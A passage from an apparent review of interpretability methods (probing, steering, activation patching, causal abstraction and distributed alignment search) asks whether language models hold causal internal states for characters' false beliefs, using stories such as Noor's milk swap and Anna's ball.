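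Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, raise a further difficulty with misrepresentation for their own account. They treat an internal state as playing the part of a variable in a simple algorithm, with its content determined by what causes it and what it affects. Suppose a model handles ordinary false-belief stories well but goes wrong when the container is transparent. One description is that it tracks beliefs and misrepresents Sam's. Another is that it correctly tracks what the label would lead someone to expect, which usually matches the person's belief. The second description fits all the model's answers, including the mistakes, and implies that the model has misrepresented nothing. Calling the answer about Sam a misrepresentation therefore requires a reason to prefer the first description, even though it fits slightly less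 well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that it might be simpler, or that the larger system might treat the output as an error to be corrected. Either reason could apply to a language model, but an intervention alone doesn't show that either does.

The remaining disagreement is about what exactly counts as use. Yetman objects that "a role appropriate for belief" is too vague and would instead require a part in the mechanism behind robust behaviour related to the feature. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the role vague because nobody knows the overall algorithm by which a model turns its beliefs into text. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two would produce very different outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein contrast this with grammar, where changing "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are".

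In this respect, a state about David's belief is closer to the grammatical case than to the model's own beliefs. The story and the question determine what the model should answer if David thinks the wine is in the fridge, at least when the model is trying to answer correctly. Researchers can therefore predict a specific change before they run the experiment, and test for that change rather than just any change.

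### Six conditions, from weaker to stronger

Together, the proposals and Woodward's account suggest six conditions for saying that a belief-attributing state causes a model's answers. None of these authors ranks the conditions, but they are listed here roughly in order of how demanding they are. Condition 2 implies condition 1, but the later conditions are partly independent of one another. A state can meet any of the conditions to varying degrees. Conditions 1 to 4 concern whether the state produces the answer in a way that suits its content. Conditions 5 and 6 help establish that this content is David's belief rather than something similar.

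1. Changing the state changes the answer. This is Woodward's basic test for a cause. David was away, the model is about to say "garage", and researchers overwrite the state. If "garage" becomes less probable, the state meets the condition. So would almost any activation that the model needs in order to write a sensible sentence, since scrambling it would also make "garage" less probable.

2. The answer changes to the one that the new content predicts. When researchers change the state from "David thinks the wine is in the garage" to "David thinks the wine is in the fridge", the model should say "fridge". Harding's phrase "in an expected way" expresses this demand, and so does a remark by the philosopher Rosa Cao, quoted by Yetman, that behaviour should change in ways intelligibly related to the content. A story with only two places makes the test too easy, because an intervention that merely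 suppresses "garage" may leave "fridge" as the next most likely word. It is more convincing if researchers can set the state to a third place, such as the cellar, and the model then says "cellar".

3. The story's evidence reaches the answer through the state. A state could control the answer whenever researchers push it and still not be the means by which the model takes account of what David saw. To find out, they can change the story so that David watches Marta move the wine, while holding the state at the value it had when he was away. If the evidence travels through the state, the model will still say "garage". If it says "fridge", the evidence has another route. Woodward's account separates causes by route in this way, by fixing the variables in between, and Geiger and colleagues likewise look at a state's causes as well as its effects.

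4. The state does this work in runs that nobody has altered. Researchers might insert numbers far larger than any story produces and so activate a pathway that normally lies idle. The model would say "fridge" on cue, although in ordinary runs it had simply been repeating the last place named. Interventionists draw a related distinction between the claim that smoking causes cancer and the claim that Jones's smoking caused his. The interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues describe use only values that the network reaches on real inputs. This removes the most artificial cases, but a normal value can still end up among activations from another story that it would never ordinarily accompany.

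5. Other answers stay the same. This is Harding's control condition applied to what the model says. It is best to start from a story in which David watched the move, so that he, Marta and the facts all agree on the fridge. Researchers then set David's state to "garage". The model should say that David will look in the garage, but that Marta will look in the fridge and that the wine is in the fridge. If all three answers change, the state may have been about the wine itself, or the intervention may have changed several states at once. Starting from the story in which David was away would show less. The wine is already in the fridge there, so setting his state to "fridge" could not reveal an unwanted change to the model's view of the facts.

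6. The same state drives several kinds of answer. If researchers set David's state to "fridge", the model should predict that he will look there and that he will tell a thirsty guest to look there too. Asked why he walked to the fridge, it should answer that he thought the wine was in it. Yetman's demand for robust behaviour across tasks is the main source of this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity extends it to other subjects, so that the same kind of state should also work for a story about a lost passport. They regard uniformity as partly a matter of convenience for the researcher, and cite some evidence against a strong form of it: the direction that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between positive and negative phrasings. A model might likewise keep track of David's belief in a piecemeal way, with one state behind its predictions of what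 he will do and another behind its explanations. Each state could then meet the other five conditions for its own kind of question, and the model would still have no single state that served as David's belief.

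## Reading beliefs out of activations and steering with them

Researchers have to find a belief-attributing state before they can change it, and they usually start with a probe, a small separate classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. Much of this work uses BigToM, a set of short stories that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues created in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

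### Training and testing a probe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, followed each version with one of two statements about the pitcher. This gives four texts per story:

| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true, and Noor believes it | false, and Noor doesn't believe it |
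| Noor doesn't see the swap | true, but Noor doesn't believe it | false, but Noor believes it |

Each text has two labels, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether Noor believes it. The researchers run the model on the text and record its activations at the last token. Zhu and colleagues recorded the output of each attention head separately. If *x* is the list of numbers from one head, a probe for Noor's belief computes

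*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*x* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *x*, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that Noor believes the statement. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average, over all the training texts, of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 if Noor believes the statement and 0 if she doesn't. This penalty is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on texts that it has not seen, and repeat the procedure for every head.

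A score well above 50% means that the activations carry information about Noor's belief that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the probe's training doesn't depend on what later layers do with *x*. Even when a property is perfectly decodable from activations, swapping them into another run may not change the answer to reflect that property.

### Probes that learn something else

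A probe with many weights may also succeed by memorising its training examples or by working out the answer itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word an arbitrary label that stayed the same across sentences, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. If a probe does well on such a task, it can memorise enough that its score on the real task is only weak evidence about the activations.

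Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, adapted the idea to probes for characters' beliefs, the largest of which had 16,385 adjustable numbers. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to chance. This is a weak check, since no probe of any size could predict shuffled labels on texts it hadn't seen. In a more informative check, they kept only the few directions along which the activations varied most, and much smaller probes still recovered most of the original accuracy.

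Neither check rules out spurious correlations, although Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief instead. Shuffling breaks the labels' link both to Noor's belief and to any wording that goes with it. A probe that relied entirely on the wording would pass both checks.

Herrmann and Levinstein's truth probes, which failed on negated sentences, had this kind of fault, but later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 classifier that reached 94% on unambiguous truths and lies, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, and that steering along probe directions reliably changed models' behavior, though coherence between related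 statements was only moderate. These findings all concern what a model itself treats as true.

Negation is also a problem for probing characters' beliefs in BigToM. In the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the false-belief versions typically say that the character "does not notice" or "does not see" the crucial event, while the true-belief versions say that the character does. A probe could therefore match Noor's belief every time by using the word "not" and the type of milk named in the statement.

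### What the probes found

Zhu and colleagues probed Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has about a thousand attention heads. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true, and the best probe for this scored 97.8%. Probes for the character's belief did no better than chance on most heads. The best averaged 78.3% over 100 splits of the data, and the top ten heads were all in the same layer, which makes the result less likely to be luck from testing a thousand heads.

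The lower score, 78% for Noor's belief, is the more interesting one. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names, and neither fact alone predicts the label better than chance. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it would fail if a head recorded the two facts separately. The score therefore suggests that the model had already combined them to some extent. Accuracy rose when Zhu and colleagues tried probes with an extra layer, but such a probe can combine the facts itself.

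They also trained a probe to sort the texts into the four categories in the table, and it scored 79.0% at best, compared with 25% for guessing. This task demands less of the model, because each category is one pairing of the two facts, and a linear four-way classifier can tell the pairings apart even if the head keeps the facts separate. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes the decoding results to mean that the model keeps the character's perspective separate from an omniscient reader's. That may be right, but the four-way result would look the same if a head encoded only whether Noor had seen the swap and whether the statement was true.

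Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to twelve models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, this time reading the residual stream. In every model, probes easily decoded whether the statement was true, with 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Characters' beliefs were harder to decode, with accuracy around 80% for Llama-2 at 13 billion parameters and around 60% for Pythia at 12 billion. Further training on instructions and human feedback raised accuracy on beliefs by as much as 29 points in smaller models. Prakash and colleagues swap this study's contribution with Herrmann and Levinstein's when they describe earlier work.

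The belief probes were also fragile. Their accuracy dropped when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added a second statement from an unrelated story. It also tended to drop when the prompt specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, although this should have made the task clearer. Accuracy improved when the story explicitly stated Noor's initial belief. The accuracy of probes for the facts hardly dropped with any of these changes. If a model has a state for Noor's belief, either the state itself or the form it takes in the activations depends on details unrelated to her.

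### Pushing activations along a direction

A trained probe also supplies a direction. Moving *x* along the weights *w* makes the probe more confident that Noor believes the statement, and researchers can make that move while the model is running. Zhu and colleagues used a method called inference-time intervention, which replaces a head's output *x* with

*x* + *ασθ*

where *θ* is the direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and *α* sets the strength of the push. They did this in the 16 heads with the most accurate probes each time the model produced a token. The model now had to read a story and choose between two answers about what the character believed. The table gives Mistral's accuracy in per cent. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model was right about both versions.

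| Direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes the statement" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "the statement is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The last push doubled the false-belief score, while random pushes of the same kind barely changed it. So these directions affect the answer, which a probe alone could not have shown. But pushing along the direction fitted specifically to the character's belief had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger signal about the facts masked its effect.

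The direction that worked best came from the four-way probe, and it may combine "the statement is false" with "the character missed the event". Pushing a model towards "the character missed the event" should make it treat characters as ignorant whether they are or not, so it would do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as Mistral did. DeepSeek-7B's results fit this explanation even better. Its false-belief score rose from 47% to 74% and its true-belief score fell from 73% to 63%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions barely moved, from 37% to 38%. The model had changed which answer it favoured without getting noticeably better at telling the two situations apart.

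Some of the evidence favours Zhu and colleagues' reading, that the directions are general representations of belief. Pushing Mistral's activations along the direction they found with questions about belief also raised its false-belief score on questions about what the character would do, from 30% to 40%. On questions that infer a belief from an action, the score rose from 22% to 38%, though the true-belief score fell by 18 points. On stories from another dataset, ToMi, false-belief accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge stayed at about 57.5%, so the push didn't disrupt the model in general. However, none of these tests included questions about what was really in the pitcher or what the coworker believed, and the answers to those should stay the same if the push affects only the model's representation of Noor's belief.

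### One vector for every story

Bortoletto and colleagues also tried a simpler method, contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. For each training story they ran the model once with the right statement of the character's belief and once with the wrong one. They then averaged the difference in the residual stream at layer *l*:

*v*<sub>*l*</sub> = average of [*a*<sub>*l*</sub>(story, right belief) − *a*<sub>*l*</sub>(story, wrong belief)]

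With a multiple of this vector added at every position after the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 got both versions right for 91% of the stories, up from 47%. With inference-time intervention, it got both right for 59%. The same vector raised its score on inferring beliefs from actions from 31% to 87%.

The separate true-belief and false-belief scores are harder to interpret. For the base model of the same size, Bortoletto and colleagues report 85% and 88% after steering. If both scores came from the same steering strength, the model would have to answer correctly in both versions of at least 73% of the stories, but the reported figure is 66%. They probably chose the strength separately for each score. The combined score avoids this problem because a single setting has to produce both right answers.

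A combined score of 91% is hard to attribute to a general bias. The vector is the same for both versions of a story, so it can't carry information about whether Noor saw the swap. The model must get that from the text, and steering evidently helped it use the text better. Because the vector is also the same for every story, it can't represent any particular belief, such as Noor's belief about the milk. It might mean something like "answer from the character's point of view" or, since it comes from contrasting right statements with wrong ones, "give the right answer". A control task gives some support to the second reading. In this task the event was irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the latte, and steering improved every model's score there as well. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector does no harm, but we would also expect it if the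 vector helped with more than attributing false beliefs.

### Steering models that watch videos

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied probes and inference-time intervention to two video-and-text models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of short videos and descriptions in which two coloured triangles move between three rooms. The yellow triangle sees the white one enter the red room, and yellow then goes into the green room. The white triangle later moves to the purple room. Yellow sees this move if it has left its door open. If it has shut the door, it should still believe that white is in the red room.

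The probes separated correct from incorrect examples in many heads from the middle layers onwards. Li and colleagues plot the accuracy of each head but don't give an overall figure. It isn't obvious what the probes detect. For the false-belief stories, the correct examples used video from yellow's viewpoint and the incorrect ones used video that showed everything, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting which video the model had received.

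Steering raised the share of stories that LLaVA got right in both versions from 0.8% to 22.0%, a large change but still below the 25% expected from random guessing. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 23.6% to 31.2%. Li and colleagues also report that Qwen2-VL's true-belief score rose from 26.6% to 60.4%, with a false-belief score of 97.4%. These figures can't all be right, because a model with those two scores would get at least 57.8% of stories right in both versions. They give the true-belief gain as 33.8 points. If 33.8% was instead the score after steering, the minimum would be 31.2%, which matches the reported share. The true-belief score therefore probably improved by about 7 points rather than 34.

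### Damaging the weights instead

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed a model's weights rather than its activations. The researchers estimated how strongly each weight affected performance on false-belief stories and their controls, and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary text. They then set the selected weights, at most 0.005% of any matrix, to the average of the remaining ones. Llama-3-8B's average score on Kosinski's false-belief tasks and their controls fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Changing randomly chosen weights had no such effect.

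The models also became worse at copying out a passage, especially a long one, and most did worse on a general knowledge test, so the damage was not specific to beliefs. Wu and colleagues trace this to the way the models encode word order. Most of them rotate certain internal vectors by an angle that depends on a word's position, and the selected weights acted on the part of those vectors where activity was strongest. Changing these weights disrupted which words the models attended to. In Jamba, a model that doesn't use this scheme, no choice of weights caused a significant drop in performance. Following the story about Noor requires keeping track of the order of events, so a model that loses track of word order will get her belief wrong without losing any internal representation of it.

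Wu and colleagues also reported the setting that caused the largest drop for each model, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B improved on one kind of false-belief story, from 87.5% to 96.0%, but got worse at related stories in which the character learns the truth. The weights are also the same for every story, so at most the experiment identifies weights that a belief-attributing state might need.

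### What a successful push establishes

Steering meets the weakest condition for a causal role, that changing the state changes the answer, at least for the direction the researchers steered along. It sometimes partly meets the next condition, that the answer changes to what the new content predicts, as when Mistral switched from the facts to the character's view in many false-belief stories. But the probes learned to classify whether the character believes a statement already in the text. Strengthening that signal is different from changing "Noor thinks it's oat milk" to "Noor thinks it's soy milk". The questions also offered only two answers.

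Steering can also raise a score without changing how the model represents beliefs. Steering the middle layers affects what later heads attend to, and those heads may give more weight to the sentence about what Noor saw. Steering may also make a model less likely to hedge, or better at matching its answer to the required format. Some of Mistral's answers suggest that the effect on format was important. Zhu and colleagues list the false-belief questions that steering corrected, and in three of the first eight, the unsteered model had already described the belief correctly but put the wrong letter in front of it. For example, it chose the option saying that a chef believed his tomatoes were crushed, then wrote that he believed they were ripe and perfect when they were actually crushed. Steering corrected the letter, and the scoring counted this as an improvement in theory of mind.

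Format may also explain some of Bortoletto and colleagues' results. Without steering, the base version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three tasks. A model that always chose the option in the same position would get this result if the right answer had the same position in both versions of a story. Steering that changed which position the model chose would then change the score, regardless of its effect on the model's understanding of the story.

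Strong steering may also put a model into states it never enters otherwise. Zhu and colleagues got more invalid answers as they increased the strength, and Li and colleagues got only invalid answers beyond a certain point. They describe values of *α* up to about 50 as effective, which in their formula moves a head's output by 50 times its usual variation along the steering direction. A fixed direction also can't carry a particular belief, such as that the pitcher contains soy milk, whereas an activation recorded while the model reads another story can.

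## Swapping internal states: activation patching and causal abstraction

Activation patching inserts an activation recorded on one text into a run on another text, to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the original text is the wine story with David away, and the donor text is the version in which he watches Marta move the wine. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a procedure that has six steps for these two stories:

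1. Choose two texts that differ in the respect under study and are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Choose an activation to swap, such as the residual stream at the final word after layer 20.
3. Run the model on the donor story and save that activation.
4. Run the model on the original story, but overwrite the same activation with the saved one. Everything that depends on it then responds as usual.
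5. Compare the output with the outputs of the two unaltered runs.
6. Repeat this for other layers, positions and components.

The choice of donor determines what a swap can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A swap finds activations that carry the landmark if the donor is "The Louvre is in", and activations that carry the language if the donor is the same sentence in Italian. Ablation is less selective because it removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and so disturbs everything the component does. Millière and Buckner point out that this makes ablation hard to interpret in networks where the same numbers help encode many things.

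### Measuring the effect

Before softmax turns them into probabilities, the network's scores for the possible next tokens are called logits. A convenient measure for the wine story is the logit of "garage" minus the logit of "fridge", which is positive when the model favours "garage". Researchers then compare the change that the swap caused with the whole difference between the two stories:

effect = (original score − patched score) / (original score − donor score)

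Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the original run, −3 in the donor run and −2.4 after the swap. The effect is (3 + 2.4) / (3 + 3) = 0.9. An effect of 0 means the swap didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it moved the logit difference to the donor run's value. The effects of different activations need not add up to 1, because the same information may pass through several of them in turn.

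Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities or accuracy. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy measures only whether the answer flips, so patched scores of −0.1 and −2.4 would count the same. But logit differences can also mislead. A swap that just damages the model tends to make all answers about equally likely, which brings the difference close to 0. In the example above, that would count as an effect of 0.5. So it helps to check that the logit of "fridge" rises, not only that the logit of "garage" falls.

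### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the answer by adding to the final scores itself or by changing what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these routes. If *Y* is the output score, *Z* the component, *z*′ its new value and *M* all the other components, then

total effect = *Y*(do(*Z* = *z*′)) − *Y*

direct effect = *Y*(do(*Z* = *z*′, *M* = original values)) − *Y*

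Researchers measure the total effect of changing *Z* by letting the rest of the network respond. They measure the direct effect by changing *Z* while holding everything else at its original value, and the indirect effect by keeping *Z* at its original value while setting the other components to their changed values.

Only components at the final word position can directly affect the next word, because information from earlier positions must first pass through attention. If a model computes David's belief while processing the story, the state representing that belief can affect the answer only indirectly. A negligible direct effect is therefore not evidence that the state does not affect the answer.

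The term "indirect effect" has a second use in causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig and colleagues popularized for language models in 2020. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses this analysis as a framework for the whole field. The text is the cause, the answer is the effect, and the internal state is a mediator. The indirect effect is the part of the text's influence that passes through the state. Activation patching measures it by keeping the original story and giving the state its value from the donor story. To measure the text's direct effect, researchers switch to the donor story and hold the state at its original value. This also tests whether the evidence about what David saw reaches the answer through the state.

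Path patching is a more selective version that sends the swapped activation to only one later component, while all the others receive the original. A component might affect the answer only through a second component, or it might affect the answer directly while the second component adjusts the strength of the first one's signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can distinguish them.

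### Sufficient and necessary states

Inserting a state into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to produce an answer, while removing it from a run that has it tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and use two simple circuits to explain why.

Suppose a model outputs "garage" only if one component encodes that David was away and another encodes that the wine started in the garage. Each component is necessary, because removing its signal changes the answer, but neither is sufficient, because inserting one signal alone into a story where neither fact holds doesn't produce "garage". Now suppose two attention heads each carry David's belief to the final word, and either one is enough to produce the answer. Inserting one head's output produces the answer, but removing it has no effect because the other head still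 carries the belief. An experimenter who only removed components, one at a time, would miss both heads.

When both runs give a definite answer, a single swap tests necessity for one answer and sufficiency for the other. If "garage" disappears after the swap, the original state was necessary for it. If "fridge" replaces it, the donor state was sufficient for "fridge".

Sufficiency can also be trivial. Swapping the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer always gives the donor's answer, with an effect of exactly 1, because nothing else feeds into the output. By then the activation may hold little more than the answer itself, such as the word "fridge". Sufficiency is informative about beliefs only when the swap is made earlier in the computation or replaces only a small part of an activation.

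### When removing a state changes nothing

When researchers ablate part of a network, other parts often compensate for some of the loss. An early example came from GPT-2 Small, which completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found the attention heads that supply the name. When they disabled those heads, others that had contributed little compensated for much of the loss.

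McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this lowered the logit of the model's favoured word by less than the layer's direct effect, even though the damage could also have spread to later layers. A later attention layer often raised that logit more than it had before the replacement, and later feed-forward blocks, which normally lower it, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

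Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was removed. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

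The newest explanation is that much of this "repair" is already going on before anyone removes anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. They then varied these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (*λ* = 1) through a neutral midpoint (*λ* = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (*λ* = −1). A backup that switches on in an emergency would contribute nothing extra until the signal had fallen far enough. Instead, the contribution of a typical later component followed a nearly straight line:

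*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*

Here *own* is what the component contributes at the neutral midpoint, and the slope *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They call these 52 components counterweights, which oppose the main neurons' signal in ordinary runs and oppose it less when the signal weakens.

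Whether a model has backups or counterweights affects how to interpret an ablation. The head in the earlier example adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. If a dormant backup supplied the missing 0.3, the head had been contributing the full 0.5 and the ablation understates its role. If a counterweight had been subtracting 0.3 in response to the head all along, the head's net contribution was 0.2. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case for counterweights, since lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. But they selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, so there may still be true backups elsewhere.

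Philosophers call the problem of true backups overdetermination. Yetman imagines a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either one alone would have burned the house down, but both were causes. Similarly, a model might keep saying "garage" after researchers remove its state for David's belief, even though that state had been helping to produce the answer.

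Yetman replies that researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like and test each possible cause in turn. If they find that the answer is overdetermined, they have learned something about how the model works. In the same way, we can explain a beaver's dam-building by learning that both the sound of running water and the example of other beavers prompt it. Every science that relies on interventions faces this difficulty, so it is not a special objection to studying language models.

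The reply is right in principle, but testing causes one at a time isn't enough. If the house burns down without the fire and also without the lightning, the cause may have been something else, such as a faulty heater, so researchers also have to remove the suspected causes together. A model with 1,000 attention heads has about 500,000 pairs of heads and 166 million sets of three, so researchers need some idea of which combinations to test. Insertion helps because researchers can detect the effect of a state that is sufficient by itself even when a backup exists. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, swaps of unrelated states, and tests on new prompts.

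### From where to what

An effect of 0.9 shows that an activation carries information that distinguishes the two wine stories, but not what that information is. It could be whether David saw the move, where he thinks the wine is, or just the word "fridge". All three would give the same result because the stories offer only two places. To tell them apart, researchers need a hypothesis about the steps the model takes to reach its answer.

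The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. Given 1, 3 and 5, this algorithm computes 4 and then 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it computes 9 and then 15. Replacing the first run's intermediate sum with the second's makes the algorithm give 9 + 5 = 14. Researchers then make the same swap in the network, replacing the activation they think holds the intermediate sum in the first run with the one from the second. If the network also gives 14, which is the answer to neither problem, that is good evidence for the hypothesis.

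Causal abstraction is a general theory of such comparisons. It has three ingredients:

- a proposed algorithm, with named variables and rules for computing each one from the others
- an alignment map, which says which activations correspond to each variable and which value of the variable each activation pattern stands for
- matched interventions, which change a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network

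The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that map if, for every input and every matched intervention,

translation of the network's result = algorithm's result on the translated input and intervention

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that ablation, activation patching, steering and mediation analysis all fit this scheme. In mediation analysis, the algorithm has three variables in a chain: the text, the internal state and the answer.

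Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts. For *N* swaps,

IIA = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[network's answer after swap *i* = algorithm's answer after swap *i*]

The bracket counts as 1 when the two answers agree and as 0 when they don't. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the algorithm and the network, but an experiment can try only some of them. The score also depends on which swaps researchers include. If the algorithm predicts no change for half of the swaps, an activation that has no effect on the answer will score 50% on a model that answers correctly.

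### A ball and four places

Swapping internal states to study beliefs requires stories with more than two places. In the original story, Anna puts the ball in the basket and leaves, and Ben moves it to the box. When asked where Anna thinks the ball is, the model should say "basket". In the donor story, Anna puts the ball in the drawer and watches Ben move it to the bag, so the correct answer is "bag".

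A simple algorithm for these stories has four variables: where Anna put the ball, where Ben moved it, whether she saw the move, and where she believes the ball is. If she saw the move, the believed place is where Ben moved the ball. Otherwise it is where she put it. The answer is the believed place. Swapping one variable at a time from the donor story into the original gives four different predictions:

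| Variable swapped | Original value | Donor value | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Anna put the ball | basket | drawer | drawer |
| Where Ben moved it | box | bag | basket |
| Did she see the move? | no | yes | box |
| Believed place | basket | bag | bag |

If the activation carries only whether Anna saw the move, the model should answer "box" after the swap, because that is where Ben moved the ball in the original story. If the activation carries the place where Anna believes the ball is, the model should answer "bag", as it does in the donor run. The swap can therefore show which variable the activation carries. "Box" is especially informative because neither unaltered run gives that answer, so copying the donor's answer couldn't produce it. Prakash and colleagues obtained answers like this that belonged to neither run.

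"Basket" is the least informative result, because the model would also output it if the swap had no effect. Researchers trying to find the activation for Ben's move should start from a story in which Anna watches the move, because a new destination would then change her belief.

An answer of "bag" needs more checks because, in the donor story, the bag is where Anna thinks the ball is, where it really is, and the word the model is about to produce. A second donor story in which Anna leaves before Ben moves the ball separates the first two, since she then believes it is in the drawer. Taking the activation from the words of the story, before any question appears, helps with the third because the answer depends on the question.

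Even so, an activation might carry the first three variables separately, with later layers combining them. Swapping all three together would then give the same answer as swapping the believed place, for every donor story. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, found this problem in a model that classified whether one sentence implied another. Part of its activations seemed to represent whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and swaps gave the predicted result every time. But closer inspection showed that this part consisted of separate representations of the two words. For the ball story, researchers would have to look inside the apparent belief state for a smaller part whose swap yields "box". If they find one, then at that point the model has not yet computed what Anna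 believes.

### Finding the right part of an activation

A variable is seldom stored in its own separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can hide an algorithm, using a small network that computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are true. Its two hidden neurons encode the inputs as 1 for true and 0 for false, but rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. The network outputs "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. Its outputs are always correct, but swapping single neurons gives wrong results. Suppose the original inputs are (false, true) and the donor inputs are (true, true). Replacing the first input's value with the donor's should change the output to "true", but swapping the first neuron raises the sum to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

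Their solution, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for directions in the activation instead of neurons. It replaces the original activation *h*<sub>original</sub> with

*h*′ = *h*<sub>original</sub> + *P*(*h*<sub>donor</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>)

*P* projects the difference between the donor and original activations onto a learned subspace, keeping the part that lies in that subspace and discarding the rest. If *P* kept the whole difference, *h*′ would be the donor activation and the method would be ordinary patching.

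In the small network, the direction for the first input is (0.94, 0.34). The original input is (false, true), with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the donor input is (true, false), with activation (0.94, 0.34). The donor activation minus the original is (1.28, −0.60), and the projection of this difference onto the first input's direction is (0.94, 0.34). Adding the projection to the original activation gives (0.60, 1.28). These components sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", which is correct when both inputs are true. It outputs "false" on both unaltered runs, and would also output "false" if the whole activation were swapped.

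In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. DAS starts with arbitrary ones, makes many swaps, and adjusts the directions each time to make the algorithm's predicted answer more probable. The model's weights stay fixed. For Anna's believed place, the training pairs would be stories like the two above, with "bag" as the target answer. Researchers have to choose the number of directions, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a form of DAS that also sets aside a subspace for activity irrelevant to the task.

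DAS trains on the same outcome that counts as success, so it may find directions that can control the answer but that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

### Which conditions the methods can test

The methods differ in how many of the six conditions for a causal role they can test:

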